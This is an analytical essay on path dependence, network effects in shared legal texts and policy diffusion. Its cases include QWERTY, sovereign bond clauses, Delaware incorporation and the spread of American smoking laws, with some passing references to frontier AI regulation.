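The best-known dispute about increasing returns concerns typewriters. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the keys so that the typebars for most words came up from different directions and jammed less often. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that this layout, QWERTY, won because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought the machine they could find typists for, and learners chose the keyboard that offices had. The Dvorak layout of the 1930s came too late, although its supporters reported that it was much faster.

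Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the experiments favouring Dvorak were dubious. They cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most, and tests suggesting that retraining typists would never recover its cost. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, told Puffert that about 10% was more accurate. On either figure, QWERTY is not much worse than Dvorak, and the case for keeping it looks sound. Liebowitz and Margolis were less convincing on how QWERTY won, because they argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival keyboards but offered no evidence that any did so when touch typing was new.

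They also distinguished three degrees of path dependence, which has proved more useful than their typewriter example. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. For example, a fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral runs anticlockwise, but nobody is worse off with the clockwise clocks that became standard. In second-degree path dependence, people regret the choice in hindsight, but they could not have known better, or correcting it would cost more than it is worth. In third-degree path dependence, people failed to choose a better outcome that was feasible at a worthwhile cost.

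Only third-degree path dependence is a remediable error. Margolis and Liebowitz, in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, held that it rests on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions". In Arthur's example, everyone chooses A although B would have been worth more later. If a company owned B, it could sell below cost at first. Since A has no users either, B needs a discount of 6 for its first buyer, 3 for its eleventh, and none from the twenty-first. The company would capture the market for about 63 in total, and it could recover the money from later buyers, to whom B is worth far more than A.

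This is a good argument about products, but nobody owns a statute. A company with a better incident-reporting law in mind can't subsidize the first twenty states to pass it and then charge the rest. A legislature that subsidized early adoption would bear the burden during its own term, while the benefits went to whoever held office later. Pierson tells how David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused in 1981 to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances, which he called "some other guy's problem". Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) reported no empirical support for inferior lock-in in private markets, but cautioned: "In nonmarket contexts less is known."

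Pierson and Puffert also reply that remediability is the wrong standard for a historian. If builders in the 1830s could not foresee through-traffic, their choice of railway gauge was not a mistake, but it still explains why trains stop at a border today. This is a fair point about explanation, but for someone deciding whether to replace a rule now, Liebowitz and Margolis ask the right question, which is whether the gain exceeds the full cost of switching.

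British coal wagons come closest to a third-degree case, and a legal rule helped keep them in use. Well into the twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons that mostly belonged to collieries and other private owners. The historian Peter Scott estimates that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But regulation obliged the railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate their owners, and replacing them would have saved little until a large share had gone. Nothing changed until the government nationalized the coal industry and the railways after the Second World War. Another historian, Van Vleck, argues that the small wagons suited small deliveries, though Scott found few customers who needed them.

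Whether the case is third-degree path dependence depends on what it would have cost to change the law earlier, which Scott did not estimate. The case does show that a regulation can outlast its purpose by decades at great expense. It happened in one country, with no foreign partner to match, so a rule can be long-lived without being a product of harmonization.

Nationalization solved the problem because one owner could replace wagons and rules together. Pierson accepts that governments can sometimes arrange such a switch, and gives Britain's move to metric units as an example. He thinks it worked because switching costs were low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to change at once. The move was incomplete, though, since British road signs still give distances in miles.

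### Increasing returns without path dependence

The political scientist Scott Page accepts much of this but has argued that increasing returns neither imply path dependence nor follow from it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, his introduction to Arthur's 1989 article for a later collection, Page nonetheless credits the article with showing that markets pick the best technology only under certain conditions.

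Increasing returns don't always lock in an early rule. If every adopter in the worked example prefers A by 2 and the gain stays at 0.5, returns still increase, but A wins whatever order the adopters arrive in. The order also doesn't matter if experience with one option helps the other equally. For example, an inspector who has learned to read companies' safety plans under one statute can probably read them under its replacement, in which case years of learning do little to tie the state to the old statute.

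The order of events can settle an outcome even without increasing returns. Suppose a town has one empty plot, which a school and a clinic both want, and gives it to whichever applies first. If the clinic does, the shortage of land blocks the school, even if the clinic becomes no more valuable with each year it stands there. Crowded legislative calendars could work in the same way, with one bill keeping another out for a session.

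Pierson uses "path dependence" only for self-reinforcing processes, so he can treat the town plot case as a matter of definition. Page's other point is harder to set aside. Set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations are all easy to find in a regulation, but they show that it is locked in only if the gains belong to that particular rule, would be lost under another, and outweigh what the better rule offers.

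### Rabitz on weak early rules and bound late ones

*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) applies lock-in to agreements between countries. It starts from the "dilemma of control" that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, regulators can still steer it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.

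Rabitz adds a reason why countries fail to act even when early action would help. At first, governments disagree about the risks, which are still uncertain, and a few countries hold most of the technology. Those countries want freedom to use it, while the others want protection or a share, so governments settle for declarations and guidelines. Binding agreements become possible as knowledge and equipment spread. But by then the technology has developed alongside industries, agencies and habits, and the early guidelines help entrench it. Negotiators turn those guidelines into treaties with little change to their content.

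Rabitz's example of the early stage is synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. Research is concentrated in a handful of industrialized countries and China. Poorer countries have asked for technology transfer or protection from risks, and the United States has resisted rules that would burden its companies. So far this has produced mostly non-binding texts, such as the World Health Organization's guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. This fits the claim about weak early rules, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that governments see little reason to bind themselves over products that hardly exist. The example can't test the claim about lock-in because, as Rabitz says, there is no sign of lock-in yet.

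Evidence for the rest of the theory has to come from nuclear power. In the 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency issued non-binding guidance on protecting nuclear material, and a 1980 convention made it binding. Within about a year of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states agreed on treaties on notification and assistance, which largely wrote existing practice into law. The Convention on Nuclear Safety did the same for technical standards in 1994, but its provisions for reporting and review were weak. Critics were still asking for stronger oversight after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The shift from non-binding to binding rules is well documented, but strikingly, even Chernobyl did not produce a different kind of regime.

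It is much less clear whether lock-in is the cause. Rabitz treats the fact that change stayed incremental even after Chernobyl as evidence of lock-in, but incremental change is also what lock-in is supposed to explain. His claim that states would have built a stronger regime without lock-in is a counterfactual that rests largely on scholars who think a stronger regime would be better. Governments may simply not want international inspectors to have power over their reactors. He also cites Kamminga, who traced the regime's defects to the nuclear industry's preferences, but that is a case of a rule with powerful defenders. None of this shows that any state would have accepted tougher oversight if the others had.

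The timing is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Governments signed binding conventions on liability for nuclear accidents in 1960 and 1963, when few countries had reactors and uncertainty was high, conditions that should have made cooperation hardest. Nuclear power has also spread too unevenly to fit the theory well. As of 2024, 32 countries operated reactors, but China, France and the United States had half of them. The nuclear case is good evidence that early guidelines shape later treaties, but it gives only weak support to the claim that they prevent better treaties.

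On AI, Rabitz says only that deep uncertainty and the concentration of research should make cooperation hard. Yet frontier safety frameworks have already gone through something like the hardening he describes, moving from promises made in Seoul to a legal duty in California in about nineteen months. That is very little time for lock-in to build up, and California's legislators had a simpler reason to reuse the idea, since the major developers were already writing frameworks.

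## Network effects in shared legal texts

When several states enact the same legal text, each person who uses it benefits from the others' use. Judges in one state can read how judges elsewhere applied it. Lawyers who know one state's version can advise on all of them, companies can reuse their forms, and auditors can use the same checklist in every state. Economists call these gains network effects, a term associated with products like telephones, which become more useful to each owner as more people have one. Most of the evidence comes from contracts, because companies and governments choose their own wording and researchers can trace who copied whom.

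Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, divided the gains from shared clauses into learning benefits and network benefits. Learning benefits come from past use and pass only from earlier users to later ones. A company that copies an older clause gets wording whose mistakes others have found, which judges have interpreted and which investors recognize. Network benefits depend on future use and pass between all current users. As long as enough other companies still have the clause, new rulings keep its meaning up to date and lawyers stay familiar with it.

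Suppose 61 companies use the same clause. For each company, past rulings on the clause are worth 3 points and each of the other 60 users adds 0.1, for a total of 9. A new clause is better in substance by 5 points. A company that switches alone loses 9 points and gains 5, so it stays, even though each company would have 5 + 6 = 11 points if all 61 switched together. If past rulings were worth 7 points, staying would give each company 13, and the companies would be right to keep the old clause. Past rulings remain when other users leave, so only the value that comes from other users can trap companies in a worse clause, as it trapped the ten jurisdictions.

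Kahan and Klausner also proposed that lawyers' caution could keep a standard clause in use even without network effects. Clients judge a lawyer mostly by how contracts turn out, and a standard clause has more predictable results than a new one, so a cautious lawyer may use it even when a tailored clause would serve the client better. They made no claim about how common this is.

### Delaware charters and takeover covenants

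An American company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law then governs the relationship between its managers and shareholders. Klausner argued in 1995 that network effects help explain why so many choose Delaware. *The Contractarian Theory of Corporate Law* (Klausner, 2006) reviews later evidence, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it. Robert Daines studied over 6,000 companies that went public between 1978 and 2000. About half incorporated in Delaware, rising to more than 70% in the second half of the period. Of those that incorporated outside their home state, 95% chose Delaware. Klausner read 310 company charters for one study and more than 300 for another, and found no significant variety except in takeover defences.

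Klausner doubted that Delaware's law simply suits everyone, because companies had adopted independent boards and audit committees in practice, yet none of the charters he had studied committed a company to them. He called learning and network effects "a plausible inference", which seems about right. Network effects also have limits. About 70% of companies based in Oregon incorporated there, although no company from elsewhere did. Daines linked such choices to local law firms that hope to keep their clients and to managers who hope to influence their home legislature.

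The Delaware case gives little reason to expect shared rules to resist change. When Delaware's legislature amends its default rules, the new version applies at once to every company there whose charter doesn't override it. Klausner credits another law professor, Henry Hansmann, with the idea that companies keep the standard terms partly because judges and legislators will update them. The network effect keeps companies with the same source of law, but that law can still change. When three legislatures have copied a statute, no single source updates it for all of them, so each must amend its own version.

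Bond covenants are closer to copied statutes, since each borrower puts the words in its own contract. In the 1980s, many takeovers loaded companies with debt and left existing bondholders with riskier bonds. Crabbe (1991) found in *Event Risk* that 10% of the investment-grade industrial bonds affected by major restructurings between 1983 and 1988 had fallen to speculative grade by August 1989. Borrowers responded with event-risk covenants, which typically let investors sell a bond back at face value after a takeover and a downgrade. Soon over 40% of new investment-grade industrial bonds had them, and Crabbe estimated that they may have cut borrowing costs by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points at first.

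The standard remedy let investors sell their bonds back at 100, which only partly protected them. If a takeover cut a bond's price from 108 to 97, the investor would still lose 8. Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, traced how these covenants evolved. They found moderate to strong support for learning or network effects and for switching costs, as well as significant influence from underwriters, the banks that sell the bonds. But they did not separate learning effects from network effects, and only network effects would have made borrowers wait for one another.

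### The clause that stuck and the clause that changed

Government bonds allow a better comparison, because one clause stayed in use after a damaging court ruling while another changed within about a year in the same market.

The pari passu clause, Latin for "in equal step", survived. It promises that a bond will rank equally with the government's other debts. Companies need such a clause for bankruptcy, but a government can't go bankrupt, and even specialists were unsure what the clause did in government bonds. In September 2000, a Brussels court interpreted it to bar Peru from paying its other creditors unless it also paid Elliott Associates, a hedge fund that had refused to join a debt restructuring. Peru paid Elliott $55 million to settle its claim on bonds that the fund had bought for about $11 million.

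*The Market Reaction to Legal Shocks and their Antidotes* (Bradley, Cox and Gulati, 2008) examines the prospectuses of 312 bonds that 40 countries issued under New York law between 1986 and 2007, and compares each pari passu clause with the one in the same country's previous issue. Few clauses had changed, and changes became, if anything, rarer after the Belgian ruling. The lawyers could have deleted the clause or added a footnote rejecting the ruling's interpretation of it.

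The clause that changed was the one on amending a bond's payment terms. New York bonds had normally required every holder to agree, so any holder could block a restructuring. A collective action clause lets a majority, usually 75% by value, bind the rest. Counts from the same bonds show how suddenly it arrived:

| Year | Bonds issued | With a collective action clause |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 33 | 3 |
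| 2002 | 31 | 0 |
| 2003 | 33 | 23 |
| 2004 | 32 | 28 |
| 2005 | 33 | 31 |

Borrowing costs don't explain why governments rewrote their collective action clauses but kept the pari passu clause. After allowing for credit rating, issue size and type of registration, Bradley and colleagues found that governments paid about 0.63 percentage points more over US Treasury yields in 2001–2003 than before the ruling, or $6.3 million more a year on a $1 billion bond. The pari passu clause seemed to be costing them money, while collective action clauses had no detectable effect on price once the regressions allowed for the period. The pari passu estimate is unreliable, though, because it includes the effect of anything else that raised yields in those years, and Argentina defaulted in late 2001. Bonds with the wording that the court had interpreted did pay more than others, but that difference disappears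 when the comparison allows for lasting differences between countries.

From 2001 the US Treasury, led on this by its undersecretary John Taylor, pressed the market to adopt collective action clauses. Bonds under English law had used the clauses for years and provided a working model. In February 2003 Mexico, a borrower that others watched, issued bonds under New York law with one. Others followed quickly, as in the ten-jurisdiction example once enough have moved. Bradley and colleagues report that some practitioners saw the clauses as a way of appeasing the American government. Either pressure or coordination could explain the numbers.

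Governments attacked the Belgian ruling, and nobody sponsored new pari passu wording. In January 2004, the US government and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York filed briefs against the Belgian reading, and Belgium passed a law that December to make the tactic harder. After that, a lawyer could reasonably leave the clause alone. The next delay is harder to excuse, because from 2011 courts in New York itself gave the clause a similar meaning in litigation against Argentina. According to *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017), meaningful revisions began to appear only in late 2014, after governments had issued trillions of dollars of bonds without a correction. The International Capital Market Association, a trade body, had published model wording that August. *The Pari Passu Fallacy* (Buchheit, 2018) describes the eventual redrafting as wholesale.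 So this clause, too, changed across the market once someone had supplied a common text.

Scholars still disagree about why it took so long. For *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott interviewed the people who wrote these contracts and collected bonds going back to the nineteenth century. According to the law professor David Skeel, they rejected the standard explanations in favour of one based on the large law firms that dominate the business. A review of the book on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, adds that changing a standard document can arouse suspicion and lead to costly negotiation. Baird (2017) notes in *Pari Passu Clauses as Skeuomorphs* that the usual excuses for poor boilerplate fit badly with a trillion-dollar market of expert parties.

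Network benefits are a weak explanation for the persistence of the pari passu clause in sovereign bonds, because the wording was never uniform. Italy promised payment in proportion, Mexico and Argentina promised equal ranking "in priority of payment", and China and Belize promised only that the bonds would rank equally. A country that replaced Mexico's wording with China's would have joined another large group, so it had little need to wait for others to change. The clause seems to have persisted more because of inertia and cautious lawyers. Coordination would still help in one way, because a borrower that changes a clause alone raises suspicions that it would avoid if everyone changed together.

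Boilerplate does sometimes change. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, in *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts*, followed sellers' contracts for seven years and found that sellers revised terms more often when experience could teach them something about those terms. A seller can make such changes alone because it controls its own form. In markets where many parties use one text, change without a coordinator is risky. Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024), in *Contractual Landmines*, describe stray additions to standard bond contracts that lie dormant, sometimes for years, until a default makes them valuable to one side.

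### What a departure costs, and who pays

Companies that must obey several governments gain from shared rules in a way that is easier to calculate. Assume a company spends $5 million to build a compliance system for each template, meaning each distinct set of requirements, and $0.5 million for each regime it reports to. With T templates and R regimes, its cost in millions is 5T + 0.5R. For six regimes:

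| Situation | Templates | Building | Reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six share a template | 1 | 5 | 3 | $8 million |
| One departs | 2 | 10 | 3 | $13 million |
| Two depart, for the same new template | 2 | 10 | 3 | $13 million |
| All six differ | 6 | 30 | 3 | $33 million |

The first departure costs the company $5 million. If a second regime adopts the same new template, the company pays nothing more, so companies have good reason to oppose the first departure but little reason to oppose one that copies it. If the second regime writes a third template, the company pays another $5 million.

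A company that has already built the old system would pay the same one-off $5 million if all six regimes switched together. A lone departure costs it more only in upkeep. If each system costs $1 million a year to maintain, a lone departure would cost the company $1 million a year more than a joint switch, because it would have to maintain two systems instead of one.

If a state departs from the shared text and twelve companies each pay $5 million to comply, the departure costs $60 million, none of which comes out of the state's budget. A bond issuer, by contrast, pays the extra interest that its own nonstandard clause adds. Compliance costs will therefore keep a state from departing only if companies put pressure on legislators by lobbying, withholding products or threatening to move jobs elsewhere.

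Corporate law can be used to check this step indirectly. Companies lobby state legislatures, and Daines found support for the idea that some incorporate in their home state to make lobbying easier. But the best-known result of this lobbying is special treatment, in the form of laws that protect managers from hostile takeovers. Legislators also seem fairly unconcerned about losing companies when little money is at stake. Klausner cites a study by Kahan and Ehud Kamar which found that no state except Delaware tries to attract incorporations, because the gains would be modest.

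Network effects can also keep national product standards in place. *Rational Incompatibility with International Product Standards* (Barrett and Yang, 1999) models a home industry with an established technology facing foreign producers who use an international standard. New buyers value compatibility with products already in use, and existing owners gain when new products work with theirs. A government that cares about those owners may therefore want to keep the local standard even more than the home industry does. The paper cites a 1989 congressional finding that only 17 of roughly 89,000 standards recognized in the United States had international origins. *Globalization and Standards* (Winn, 2009) describes setting technical standards as a "two-level game", in which a standard has to win acceptance at home as well as abroad.

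Lobbying by companies can therefore help keep rules uniform, but it doesn't do so reliably. It should do so where most of the affected companies operate in many regimes and few local interests want a different rule. Even then, companies need enough money at stake to make lobbying worthwhile. A $5 million rebuilding cost is 1% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the American frontier AI laws, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Companies also care what the new rule requires. If the departing state's version would save a company $1 million a year, it would recover the rebuilding cost in five years and might well lobby for the change.

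A state that leaves a shared text does bear one loss directly, though only a partial one, because its courts and regulators can no longer rely on the rulings and guidance that other states continue to produce. Klausner notes that courts outside Delaware are likely to consult Delaware's case law when they have no precedents of their own, although their statutes differ.

### Converters

A plug adapter lets a traveller use the same appliance in countries with different sockets. Economists call such devices converters, and governments have legal versions of them. Under mutual recognition, each government admits products and companies that comply with the other's rules. With an equivalence finding, one government decides that another's different rules achieve enough of the same purpose, and it may do so without getting the same treatment in return. The European Union relies heavily on mutual recognition.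 In 1979, its court ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur of 15 to 20% alcohol merely because German law required at least 25%, though Germany could keep its rule for its own producers.

In Barrett and Yang's model, buyers give users of a rival technology a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how compatible the designs are, and a producer can raise that weight only by redesigning its product. A converter would raise it without changing either design. In the ten-jurisdiction example, a state gets 8 from moving alone and 14 from staying. A converter that preserves a share c of the 9 points from matching raises the value of moving alone to 8 + 9c, so once c is above two thirds, the state does better by moving without waiting for the others.

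Companies see the same effect in their compliance costs. If the departing regime accepts the existing documents plus a $1 million supplement, a company subject to six regimes pays $9 million instead of $13 million. It then has much less reason to lobby for identical rules, so the political pressure for them falls.

Converters also help explain why accounting never settled on one standard. The SEC has accepted foreign companies' accounts under international standards since 2007, and the European Commission found American accounting rules equivalent in 2008. Suppose that, in the battle of the sexes, this raised each side's payoff for using separate standards from 1 to 4. Neither side would then give up its own standard. A common standard would no longer be stable either, because the side that had accepted the other's rules could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by returning to its own.

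Mutual recognition lets companies choose whose rules to follow. Some will choose the cheapest, and a strict state's rule then stops binding them. The European Union limits this by setting common minimum requirements for many products, which brings back some harmonization. An equivalence finding gives the strict state more control, since it can refuse or withdraw one, but a company that fears withdrawal may keep complying with both sets of rules anyway. California's SB 53 has a narrow clause of this type that lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting.

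Converters also require two rules similar enough that complying with one can stand in for complying with the other. A certificate that a company has written a safety plan is little evidence of whether its product would pass a government test, so a state that replaced plans with tests could hardly treat the two as equivalent.

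## Policy diffusion and whether copied rules last

Political scientists who study policy diffusion ask how governments come to have similar rules. In *Introduction* (2006), the opening article of a journal symposium on the worldwide spread of markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett distinguished four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. All four explain why a government adopts a policy that others already have. There is much less research on whether it then keeps the policy.

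### What passes from one government to the next

A powerful government, or an organization it influences, can coerce a weaker government by attaching rewards or penalties to its choices. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) does this when it lends on condition that a country opens its economy. In a softer form of coercion, the free trade agreement between the United States and Canada changed the market Mexico faced and left it little choice but to liberalize too.

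Competition also changes a government's incentives, even if nobody intends it to. If one textile-exporting country cuts its taxes on foreign factories, another may lose investment unless it does the same. Governments are therefore likely to respond most to countries that sell similar goods to the same customers. Scholars often count the California effect, in which a large market's strict rule spreads through the firms that sell there, as a form of competition.

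A government learns when it treats the results of another government's policy as evidence of what the policy does. The other government's policy gives it information but doesn't change its payoffs. A government emulates when it copies what it thinks a respectable government does. Between 1950 and 1970, for example, every country expanded mass schooling, whatever its ideology or level of development. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden 2008) illustrates the difference with two examples from childhood. A child who avoids a stove after seeing somebody burn a hand on it has learned. A child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did has imitated, which is the paper's word for emulation.

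Not everyone counts coercion as diffusion. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, exclude it because diffusion is about how governments react to one another's decisions, whereas a coerced government only turns outside pressure into policy. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, agreed in principle but discussed coercion because much of the literature includes it. This section includes it because a rule that a government never wanted has different prospects of lasting from one it chose. But imposed and chosen rules can be hard to tell apart. Simmons and colleagues cite the political scientist James Vreeland's argument that governments often accept IMF loans because they want somebody else to impose the conditions. Such a government would presumably keep the reform after repaying the loan.

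Other scholars sort diffusion by motive. Governments may adopt a policy to pursue their interests, honor legal rights and duties, follow an ideology, or gain recognition as responsible problem-solvers. The motive can also affect how long the policy lasts. The next government may repeal a policy that a party borrowed from its sister party abroad, but a government that changed its law because a higher court required it can't freely change it back.

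### Why adoption does not settle persistence

A diffusion study can show that a government was more likely to adopt a rule because others had it. Concluding that the government will keep the rule requires a further assumption, either that the other governments' influence continues to favor the rule after adoption, or that something else, such as the cost of switching or a crowded legislative calendar, keeps the rule in place once that influence has gone.

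If the original influence is all that supports the rule, each mechanism implies a different lifespan:

| Mechanism | What reaches the next government | How long the rule should last |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Evidence of results | Until the evidence turns against it |
| Emulation | The prestige of a model | Until the model loses its prestige |
| Competition | Gains or losses of trade and investment | Until rivals change their rules |
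| Coercion | Threats and rewards | Until the pressure ends |

Most diffusion studies record only adoptions, so they can test these predictions only indirectly. Each adoption also ends an earlier policy, even if that policy was to do nothing, so a study of how a rule spread also shows how long governments went without it.

### Smoking laws in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden followed the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000. They recorded when each city restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. For each year and each type of law, they estimated the odds that a city without the law would pass it, allowing for the city's size, income, education and other characteristics.

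Since they couldn't observe motives, they used a stand-in for each mechanism. For learning, it was the share of the state's population living in cities with the law, and for imitation, it was whether the nearest bigger city in the state had the law. For competition, they divided the total population of nearby cities without the law by the city's own population, because smokers might take their business to those cities. A small town next to a city five times its size scores 5, and the city scores 0.2. For coercion, they used state laws, especially those that preempt local ones by stopping cities from passing their own.

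Their coefficients imply these changes in the odds of adoption:

| Difference in the city's situation | Mechanism alone | Other mechanisms held constant | Same, with a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: 10 points more of the state's population has the law | +49% | +38% | +28% |
| Imitation: the nearest bigger city has the law | about +200% | +58% | +28% |
| Competition: the ratio is higher by 10 | −35% | −27% | −22% |
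| Coercion: the state preempts local laws | −94% | −94% | −94% |

Much of what looks like imitation disappears once the analysis includes the other mechanisms, mainly because cities were learning from many places, including their bigger neighbours. Shipan and Volden also conclude that imitation is short-lived while learning and competition last, but the evidence for this is thin. The imitation coefficient falls from 0.46 to 0.24 with the lag, with standard errors of 0.16 and 0.18, so chance could account for much of the drop. Even if imitation does fade, that would mean only that a city which hasn't copied its neighbour within a couple of years probably won't. It wouldn't show whether cities that did copy later dropped the policy.

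The study couldn't have detected such a change, because each city left the data once it passed the law. Shipan and Volden report that repeals were scarce. The laws lasted, but their merit is enough to explain that, since public health research found that such measures could reduce smoking without costing restaurants income.

The competition result is more informative because it concerns why cities remained without a law. Cities held back while their neighbours had no restrictions and became more likely to act once those neighbours had acted, as we would expect if the disadvantage of differing from their neighbours deterred them. The same disadvantage should have given cities with smoking laws a reason to repeal them when their neighbours had none, but few did. Competition therefore seems to have been better at delaying these laws than at undoing them, perhaps because customers never left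 or because the first cities to act were those that cared most about the issue.

### Treaties signed and taxes dropped because of rivals

Bilateral investment treaties are a clearer case of competition. These treaties give investors from one country better legal redress if the other country's government treats them badly. *Competing for Capital* (Elkins, Guzman and Simmons 2006) studied their spread between 1960 and 2000 and found that developing countries were more likely to sign when their closest competitors for trade and investment had signed. This was the strongest influence, while shared region, language and colonial history made no detectable difference. Countries drawing on IMF resources also signed more often, which may reflect pressure. Signing increased in years when treaties were associated with larger inflows of investment, which suggests learning. In a law review version of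 the paper, Elkins, Guzman and Simmons (2008) were agnostic about whether this competition helped development.

If a country signed investment treaties because its rivals had, it should lose interest in them once those rivals withdraw. Data on signatures can't test this. Investment treaties are also unusually hard to leave, since they typically run for a fixed term and keep protecting existing investors for years after a government ends them. A treaty's terms can therefore keep it in force after the competition that produced it has ended.

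Swiss taxes on bequests show more clearly how competition affects an existing policy. Since the 1980s almost all Swiss cantons (the equivalent of states) have abolished these taxes or cut them significantly. The most common argument for doing so in the cantonal parliaments was that other cantons would otherwise attract the wealthy. But the economists Marius Brülhart and Raphaël Parchet found no effect of the tax on where elderly people with high incomes chose to live. Gilardi and Wasserfallen call this kind of competition a self-fulfilling prophecy, because each canton reacted to a threat that existed only to the extent that the others believed in it too.

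The cantons moved when their rivals moved, as the theory predicts, so having the tax in common did not protect it. Simmons and colleagues describe a general pattern in which governments can sustain heavy regulation as long as their competitors regulate about as much, but once one of them liberalizes, for whatever reason, the rest have strong incentives to follow. Such competition keeps a shared rule from getting stricter, because whoever tightens it alone loses business, but it does not stop the rule from getting looser.

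The exception is a rule that is more valuable when neighbours have it too, such as a common design for infrastructure. The rivals are then in a coordination game, and competition helps keep the rule in place.

### When the evidence turns

A government that adopted a rule because of its results elsewhere should drop it if the results turn bad. Economists model such learning as Bayesian updating, in which a government revises the probability of a claim as evidence comes in. Suppose a government thinks a rule is as likely to work as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a favourable report is twice as likely if the rule works as if it doesn't. Each favourable report then doubles the odds, and each unfavourable one, if it is equally strong evidence, halves them. After three favourable reports the odds are 8 to 1. Four unfavourable reports after that would lower them to 1 to 2, and the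 government should reconsider the rule.

Copying other governments' rules becomes unreliable when governments see one another's decisions but not the evidence behind them. Suppose fifty states decide in turn whether to adopt a rule. Each starts with even odds that the rule is good and has one report of its own, which doubles those odds if favourable and halves them if unfavourable. If the first two states adopt the rule, the third can infer that both had favourable reports, which puts the odds at 4 to 1. Even if its own report is unfavourable, the odds are still 2 to 1, so it adopts the rule too. Every later state is in the same position, so all fifty adopt the rule based on two reports, which economists call herd behaviour.

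A rule that spread in this way has many adopters but little evidence behind it. A public study as telling as four unfavourable reports would cut the odds from 4:1 to 1:4, so even a state whose own report had been favourable should want to repeal the rule. If the fifty states had each adopted it on independent favourable evidence that everyone could see, the same study would hardly matter. The number of adopters is therefore a poor guide to how well a rule that spread through learning would survive new evidence.

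Once every state has a rule, it is hard to carry out a convincing study of whether it works, as Romano complained of the Basel accords. If every state has a safety rule and three accidents a year, the rule could be working or doing nothing, so learners' estimate of the odds that it works stays roughly where it was when the last state adopted it. This is the main reason to expect learners to keep a bad rule. Researchers can still compare accidents before and after the rule, but other things will have changed in the meantime.

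Looser copying avoids part of the problem. The political scientist Kurt Weyland distinguishes between principles, such as universal health coverage, and models, such as the private pension system that Chile pioneered in the 1980s. Governments that share a principle still differ in the details, so they can compare results. Harmonized rules are usually models, and governments that copy a model closely lose that ability to compare.

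Volden (2016), in *Failures*, tested whether states abandon policies that have failed elsewhere. He compared the 50 American states in pairs, using their welfare-to-work policies from 1997 to 2002, the early years of the federal programme Temporary Assistance for Needy Families. If both states had a policy and it failed to get recipients into work, shrink the welfare rolls or reduce poverty in one of them, the other was much more likely to drop it. The effect was stronger when the two states were ideologically similar and when the state that might drop the policy had a more professional legislature.

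This is the best evidence among these studies that copied rules do not always last, but it comes from conditions that made the rules easier to drop. A welfare office can count how many recipients found jobs last year, so a failure shows up quickly even if every state has the policy. A rule meant to prevent rare disasters produces few such numbers. The policies were also only a few years old, so agencies had had little time to build around them. The Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures* quotes Volden as saying that states learn from failure "only if" their legislature is highly professional. His abstract makes the weaker claim that such learning is more common in those states.

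In an earlier study with a different result, Frederick Boehmke and Richard Witmer found that learning from other states helped to explain a state's first agreement to allow casinos on Native American land but not its later ones, because by then the state had its own experience to go on. The findings are compatible if a state watches others closely while a policy is new and relies more on its own record later. In that case, a failure in a neighboring state would be most likely to make a state abandon a rule in the rule's first few years.

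Learning from other states can also be circular. Shipan and Volden suggest that policymakers may take a policy's wide adoption without repeals as a sign of success. If other states have kept the policy only because their legislatures are busy, policymakers are mistaking inertia for approval. A single repeal, even for unrelated reasons, might then influence other states more than it should.

### When prestige fades or pressure ends

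Emulation protects a rule differently. As a policy becomes widely accepted, the burden of proof shifts from its advocates to its opponents (Gilardi 2016, *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*). This makes a copied rule harder to remove, but only while other governments treat it as normal. An emulator would change its rule if the governments it admires changed theirs, so the rule passes the test for one that lasts because others have it. A change by a few admired governments could be enough, even if most others kept the rule.

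The evidence on this is weak, because none of these studies tracked a model that lost its prestige. Opinions about policies do shift. Simmons and colleagues note that people expected tariffs to do very different things in 1880, 1947 and 1995. But experience with tariffs also changed those views, so one can't attribute the later cuts to fashion alone.

Governments may copy a rule for show and keep it for the same reason. Ghana adopted inflation targeting in 2009, when it was the respected policy among central banks, with a loose target of 7 to 9%. Prices rose by more than 19% that year. The sociologists David Strang and Patricia Chang found that many countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but only developed countries spent more on welfare as a result. A rule that demands nothing is easy to keep, so its survival doesn't show that it is locked in. Counting statutes would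 therefore give a misleading picture of how much regulation governments share in practice.

Federal highway funding in the United States offers a rough test of whether coerced rules last after the coercion ends. The threat of losing this money pushed states to lower their speed limits and raise their drinking ages. Congress withdrew the speed-limit condition in 1995, about two decades after introducing it, and by the end of 1996 more than twenty states had raised the limit on their interstate highways. Montana went back to having no numerical daytime limit for cars. The drinking-age condition is still in force, and every state still has a minimum age of 21. This isn't a clean comparison, because voters may dislike slow driving more than they dislike a high drinking age. But two decades of a common speed limit did not make it last in the states that had only tolerated it. States that kept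 the lower limit had presumably come to prefer it or had not yet got around to changing it.

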